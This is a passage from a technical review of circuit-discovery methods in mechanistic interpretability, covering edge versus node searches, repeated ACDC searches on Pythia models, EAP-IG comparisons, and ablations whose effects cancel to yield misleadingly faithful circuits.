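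In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed the method for selecting edges from them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1 percent of the nonzero edge scores changed sign between samples of the data, so whether those edges appeared to help or hinder the task depended on the sample. They tried discarding such edges, and also replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimization that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score.

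The optimization found much higher total scores, but faithfulness improved only slightly. When combined with a minimum share of helpful edges, it reduced the circuit's distance from the model on IOI in GPT-2 small from 0.0308 to 0.0294, but it increased the distance in two of the six comparisons. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the scores do not measure the true importance of edges well enough, a problem that better selection cannot correct.

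Edges remain the usual unit of search in work from 2026. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) defines circuit discovery as a choice of edges, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies learned edge masks to models that process sound. To avoid running a new search for each behavior, *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single program to remove edges, with a reward for faithfulness. After training on twelve behaviors, the program also found faithful circuits for behaviors it was not trained on.

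*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by edge and node searches, that a model handles every prompt for a task in the same way. Both kinds of search average over all the prompts and return one circuit. If the model uses two mechanisms, that circuit may describe neither, even when the algorithm searches over edges rather than nodes.

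### When to search over nodes

Researchers are also still developing node searches. *Beyond Patching* (2026) computes gradients on paraphrases of the same prompts, extracts the directions the gradients share, and uses them to rank attention heads and parts of MLP blocks. The ranking is useful to researchers who want to know which components to study but do not yet need to know how information passes between them.

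Speed alone is no longer a strong reason to prefer nodes, because EAP scored every edge in 21 seconds, less time than testing 157 nodes separately would take at ACDC's speed. Nodes have a greater advantage when a researcher wants exact results for combinations. At 0.57 seconds per test, GPT-2 small's 12,246 pairs of nodes would take about two hours, while its pairs of edges would take more than nine years. A search for backup heads can therefore start with pairs of nodes and move to edges only where a pair matters more than its two nodes do separately.

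Running a node search first can also make exact edge tests practical. If it eliminates three quarters of the nodes, roughly one sixteenth of the edges remain, or about 2,000 in GPT-2 small. ACDC could test those in about 20 minutes, compared with five hours for all the edges. The node search may discard a component whose connections cancel out, like $A$ in the network with output $3B - 1.5A$, but a lenient threshold reduces that risk.

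A fast edge search can narrow the candidates for a slower method without treating all of a node's connections alike. Syed and colleagues ran EAP, then ran ACDC on the edges EAP had kept. The resulting circuit matched the hand-found Docstring circuit better than the one from EAP alone. They recommend this sequence for future work, and Bhaskar and colleagues suggest running a method such as EAP before Edge Pruning. EAP can discard both edges of an OR gate, so a researcher looking for backups would do better to narrow the search with EAP-IG, or to search from the corrupted run as well.

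## What repeated searches show about edges and their source components

A search algorithm returns one set of edges, and researchers usually report that set as the circuit for the task. Searching again with new prompts may return a different set. How much this matters depends on whether researchers then test the chosen edges or their source components.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

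Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC, the search that cuts edges one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt in their task has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with others, so it no longer indicates what to copy.

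They drew the words from four frequency bands, based on how often each word occurs in Pythia's training text, and from a control pool that mixes the bands in their natural proportions. Word length and the task were the same across bands. For each model and each of these five conditions, they ran three searches, each with fresh words. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours. The four larger models copy the right word at least 92.9 percent of the time in every band. The smallest does so only 30 to 67 percent of the time, so its results are less reliable.

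If a model handled rare and common words with different mechanisms, the searches should find different circuits, and each circuit should work best on the frequency band used to find it.

### Keeping an edge or keeping its source

Suppose a head has ten outgoing edges and the circuit includes one of them. Edge-level evaluation puts corrupted values on the other nine. Source-level evaluation leaves all ten unchanged because the head is the source of a chosen edge. If each edge adds 0.3 to the logit difference, the head contributes 0.3 in the first test and 3.0 in the second.

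Source-level evaluation is therefore equivalent to node ablation, since it ablates only nodes with no chosen outgoing edge. In a large model, it restores many edges that were not chosen. A first-layer head in Pythia-1.4B has 392 outgoing edges in the graph that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, so choosing one restores the other 391.

The difference was measured using the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions. The table gives edge-level accuracy for the whole circuits and for these shared edges alone.

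| Model | Edges in the graph | Share in a circuit | Accuracy, whole circuit | Accuracy, common edges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Source-level evaluation raised the accuracies in the last column to between 0.51 and 0.99. The gain was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where accuracy rose from 0.12 to about 0.97. No model exceeded 0.99, so the gain was at most about 37 points in Pythia-160M, 48 in Pythia-410M and 57 in Pythia-1B.

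Bayat Makou and colleagues summarize this by saying that source-level evaluation inflates "circuit accuracy" by up to 85 points, but the figure applies only to the common edges. A whole circuit in Pythia-1.4B already reaches an accuracy of 0.88 at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points. The risk of inflation is greatest for incomplete circuits. The common edges touch 48 to 91 percent of a circuit's nodes, so restoring everything those nodes send also restores most of the missing connections. A researcher who used only the source-level test on Pythia-1.4B would conclude that the common edges can do the task, although they fail on seven out of every eight prompts.

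Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend treating source-level scores as an upper bound. This fits their results but isn't a general rule, because extra edges can also lower a score, as the surplus connections among the heads of the IOI circuit did.

### Different edges, similar accuracy

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.39 means that each shares 56 percent of its edges with the other. The last column of the next table gives the expected overlap between two random sets of edges, each as large as the average circuit.

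| Model | Repeated searches, same band | Searches on different bands | Random sets of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band. The gap is statistically reliable in every model but never larger than 0.032. Most of the disagreement between two circuits therefore comes from repeating the search. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges found for a band appeared in all three searches.

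These differences hardly affected performance. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on prompts from another draw of the same band, its accuracy was between 99.0 and 101.7 percent of its accuracy on its own draw. On other bands, it was two or three percentage points lower on average. Pythia-1.4B had one larger gap. Its circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1 percent of prompts from the two more common bands right, but its circuits from the more common bands got 71.7 percent of prompts from the rarer bands right. Rare-word circuits are somewhat larger and contain most of the edges in common-word circuits, which probably explains the asymmetry.

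The edges common to all five conditions fall short of the whole circuit, but the edges shared by at least three conditions close 99 percent or more of that gap in the four larger models. These majority edges still vary somewhat from band to band, with an overlap of 0.66 in Pythia-1.4B. The part of the circuit common to every condition also makes sense as a mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the target word, as induction heads do.

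Cutting a whole circuit out of the model reduced accuracy to 0.44 percent or less in all 75 cases. The circuits found by different searches must therefore share parts the model can't do without, and differ in edges that can substitute for one another. If the model contained several complete, separate circuits and each search found one of them, cutting one would leave the others working. An ACDC search has to keep some of the substitute edges and drop the rest, and small differences between prompts can determine which ones it keeps.

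One of the tests is weaker than it looks. Bayat Makou and colleagues added band-specific edges, which they define as edges that occur in only one condition, to the common edges. They found that the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the edges' own band. But in every model the reported gain equals the entire gap between the common edges and the whole circuit, even though they report elsewhere that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. The test seems to have added all the circuit's remaining edges, including many that other bands share, which would transfer well in any case. The comparison of whole circuits doesn't have this problem and supports the same conclusion.

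The results show that the search is unstable and that several sparse sets of edges do the task about equally well, but it remains open whether the model itself has independent pathways. The paper recommends running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most of the searches find. Combining searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

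### A model with two mechanisms, and a second task

As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their test could find a difference where one existed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the right answer was a copied token, as in the main task, or an entry in a fixed table that the model had to memorize. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. This showed, without a circuit search, that the six models had two mechanisms in largely different components.

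The searches distinguished between the two rules. Repeated searches for the same rule found interchangeable circuits that overlapped by 0.79. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. When a circuit for one rule was tested on the other, it chose the right one of two answers 58 percent of the time. This is a fair but easy test of the method. Results from four-layer models with two cleanly separated mechanisms provide little evidence about whether the searches would detect partly overlapping mechanisms in a language model, a limit that Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge.

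They also repeated the core analysis on subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". Circuits from different bands again overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on one band. A circuit's advantage on its own band was at most 1.9 points and was significant only in Pythia-410M. Edges shared by at least three conditions recovered essentially all of the circuits' accuracy. But two earlier patterns disappeared. Rare words no longer gave larger circuits, and transfer from rare to common words was worse than the reverse in four of the five models. They didn't repeat the source-level comparison, so the 85-point figure comes only from the copying task.

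These results come from one model family and one kind of prompt variation, and nearly all of them from one search algorithm. The experiments could miss an own-band advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC also kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, the circuits would look the same and transfer well even though the computations differed.

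### EAP-IG on the same task

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ranked the edges with EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the corrupted and clean prompts, and kept the same number of edges as ACDC had. The resulting circuits were much less accurate than ACDC's, at 0.15 versus 0.92 in Pythia-160M and 0.02 versus 0.88 in Pythia-1.4B. To reach half the full model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC in the smallest model and five times as many in the largest.

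This is hard to reconcile with the MIB benchmark, where EAP-IG had the best average score of any method and its IOI circuits were very close to GPT-2 small. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the top-ranked edges need not connect into a working circuit. The two studies also measure success differently. MIB compares the logit of the right answer with that of one alternative, while the copying task counts a prompt as correct only if the target ranks above every other token in the vocabulary. A circuit can therefore match the model's preference for the right answer over one alternative and still rank a third token above both.

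Circuit size also affects the comparison. MIB averages over circuits of many sizes, up to the whole model. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the methods at a size they chose because ACDC's circuits did well there. This favors ACDC, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 0.02 and 0.88. A good benchmark average therefore doesn't guarantee that EAP-IG's circuit will work at the size a researcher wants for a new task. EAP-IG's circuits did support the same answer as ACDC's to the main question, since their advantage on their own band was at most 4.6 points at every size.

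### Ablations that cancel

So far, the different circuits for a task have all looked like reasonable descriptions of the model. But a search may also find a circuit that gives the right output without reflecting what the model does, which would be a more serious problem. Finer graphs give a search more chances to find such a circuit.

Suppose three edges contribute 3, 4 and −4 to an output, for a total of 3. A circuit that keeps only the first edge and replaces the others with zeros also outputs 3, so it passes a faithfulness test perfectly. But cutting only the second edge would change the output to −1, and cutting only the third would change it to 7. Both edges matter, but the test does not detect this because the effects of removing them cancel.

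A search that rewards small, faithful circuits will tend to find combinations of ablations whose effects nearly cancel, wherever they exist. In GPT-2 small, an edge search has about 43,000 times as many pairs that could cancel this way as a node search does. Testing on held-out prompts helps only if the effects no longer cancel on those prompts, and they may still cancel on prompts from the same templates.

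Cancellation can cause the same mistake in a node search, even though its graph is coarser. This would happen with node $A$ in the earlier network with output $3B - 1.5A$. The smaller IOI circuit may be another example. It closely matched the model's average score while leaving out both the Backup and the Negative Name Mover Heads, and these two omissions probably push the score in opposite directions.

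### The critique of weight-sparse circuits

The clearest demonstration of misleading circuits comes from models designed to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the models to small circuits for particular tasks. A later post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicates most of the main results with two-layer models trained on simple stories and tests whether the circuits describe what those models do.

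One test used a task the model had no reason to perform. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," the right answer was "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, which asks for "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but pruning still found a small circuit for a behavior the model doesn't have.

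Other circuits did real tasks differently from the full model. In one, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over the whole prompt. The circuit still worked because the value signals it kept were strong only at names. In another, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names after pruning.

The post also reports 100 pruning runs on a simplified version of IOI, in which the model completes "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". All the training prompts used one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Of the 100 runs, 77 gave good circuits by the usual standard, but many of these had learned only the second rule and failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81 percent of those prompts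 right, so it can't have been relying on that rule. Unlike the repeated searches on Pythia, which found different edges but similar behavior, these runs gave circuits that behaved differently when the prompts changed.

The units in these experiments were very small nodes, such as single neurons and single attention channels, so the results support the worry about fine graphs in general, not about edges in particular. The experiments also used zero ablation because it produced smaller circuits. According to the post, mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The rescaling in layer normalization also contributed to the problem, since holding the scale fixed led to much larger circuits. But that change improved behavior on new prompts in one model and worsened it in another.

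Cancellation is one proposed explanation for these results. In the discussion below *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a researcher who had seen similar effects in other work argued that, in a big enough graph, a search can get almost any result by choosing ablations whose effects offset one another. The post itself doesn't include a test of this explanation.

### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

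The proposed remedy is to stop ablating everything outside the circuit at once. If those parts really don't matter, removing any selection of them should leave the output unchanged. In the example with contributions of 3, +4 and −4, let $m_2$ and $m_3$ run from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact). The output is

$$3 + 4m_2 - 4m_3$$

which is 3 when both edges are removed or both are intact, but ranges from −1 to 7 in between. Random values of $m_2$ and $m_3$ would usually reveal the problem. An adversary, a procedure that adjusts them to do as much damage as possible, would go straight to −1 or 7.

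In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of test. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into many simple pieces and look for the pieces that matter on a given prompt. For "The princess lost her crown", adversarial pruning left 150 pieces that matter for predicting "her". Graphs pruned without random or adversarial ablation were often far smaller and looked easy to interpret, but they failed when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to remove. These graphs also often did the task much better than the model, with accuracy close to 100 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of the research that looks for subnetworks.

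That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They pruned their graphs to predict the right word, which rewards a graph for doing better than the model. Even with the adversarially pruned graph, keeping only the 150 pieces raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 1.000. Many edge searches minimize KL divergence from the model's predictions, which penalizes overconfidence. But KL divergence can't rule out cancellation, because a cancelling pair leaves the prediction unchanged.

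Edge Pruning and uniform gradient sampling already use part of the remedy, since they cut random selections of edges while they search. But as an edge's estimated probability of removal rises, the search cuts it in nearly every run, so by the end it is again removing almost everything outside the circuit together. A final test with random or adversarial cuts would be easy to add, because the same masks can describe them.

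An adversary can also be too strict. According to the discussion below the post, it can break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, and one suggested fix is to make it choose a single set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts. The purpose of the circuit also matters. If two signals cancel on every prompt, a circuit can omit both and still describe the model's behavior correctly, but its account of the mechanism is incomplete. A researcher who wants to edit the model needs to know about both signals.

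The Pythia circuits haven't been tested this way, and the evidence about them is mixed. Each outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and they kept working with new words, which an arbitrary fit would be unlikely to do. But they depend heavily on the replacement value. When means replaced the corrupted values, accuracy on a circuit's own band fell to between 0.14 and 0.68, and with zeros the three largest models almost never gave the right answer. This may be because so many unusual inputs disrupt the model, but the circuits are still known to work only under the type of ablation used to find them.

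### Coarse and fine units

If fine-grained graphs make results unstable, whole components should give more stable ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this for nodes of two sizes, on six tasks and five models. A prompt's circuit is the 10 percent of nodes with the highest attribution scores, and the task's circuit is every node that appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits. With EAP-IG scores, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 percent of a single prompt's circuit when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9 percent when they were individual neurons.

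The component circuits were stable partly because they were similar across tasks. Removing a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. Removing a task's neuron circuit harmed performance on that task much more than on others. So the neuron circuits capture something specific to the task, even though they vary from prompt to prompt.

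This supports one half of the objection, since finer units do give less repeatable circuits. But cancelling ablations can't be the reason, because the method ranks nodes by their scores and never searches for a set that reproduces the output. The choice of method also matters with coarse units. Component circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and another attribution method overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The study didn't test edges.

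### Tasks with more than one mechanism

A circuit can also be faithful because it includes too much. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, researchers mixed addition problems with prompts that list the object in each box and then ask what one box contains. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one circuit, kept the top 5 percent of edges, and scored its faithfulness on a scale where 1 means it matches the full model.

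| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks don't work on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit works on both. It combines the two circuits rather than implementing a new shared mechanism, since 98 percent of its edges also appear in at least one of them. A researcher couldn't tell this from its faithfulness or size. This is evidence that a circuit can score well without being a single mechanism. The problem differs from cancellation because the circuit has kept the edges it needs, and the mistake is to read them as one explanation.

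The same study compares variants of a single task, such as asking about the first or the eighth object in a list. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits transferred this way, and in 7 neither did. Median edge overlap for these groups was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.45, respectively. Overlap therefore can't distinguish interchangeable circuits from those that transfer in only one direction. This agrees with the advice of Bayat Makou and colleagues to compare circuits by running each on the other's prompts.

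The two studies differ on how often circuits for one task are interchangeable, probably mostly because they used different prompts. Changing the frequency of words doesn't change the copying problem, but asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require a different way of finding it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Some of the smaller failures may still be due to the search, because the researchers' threshold for failure allowed for chance variation in the test prompts but not for variation between repeated searches on the same variant.
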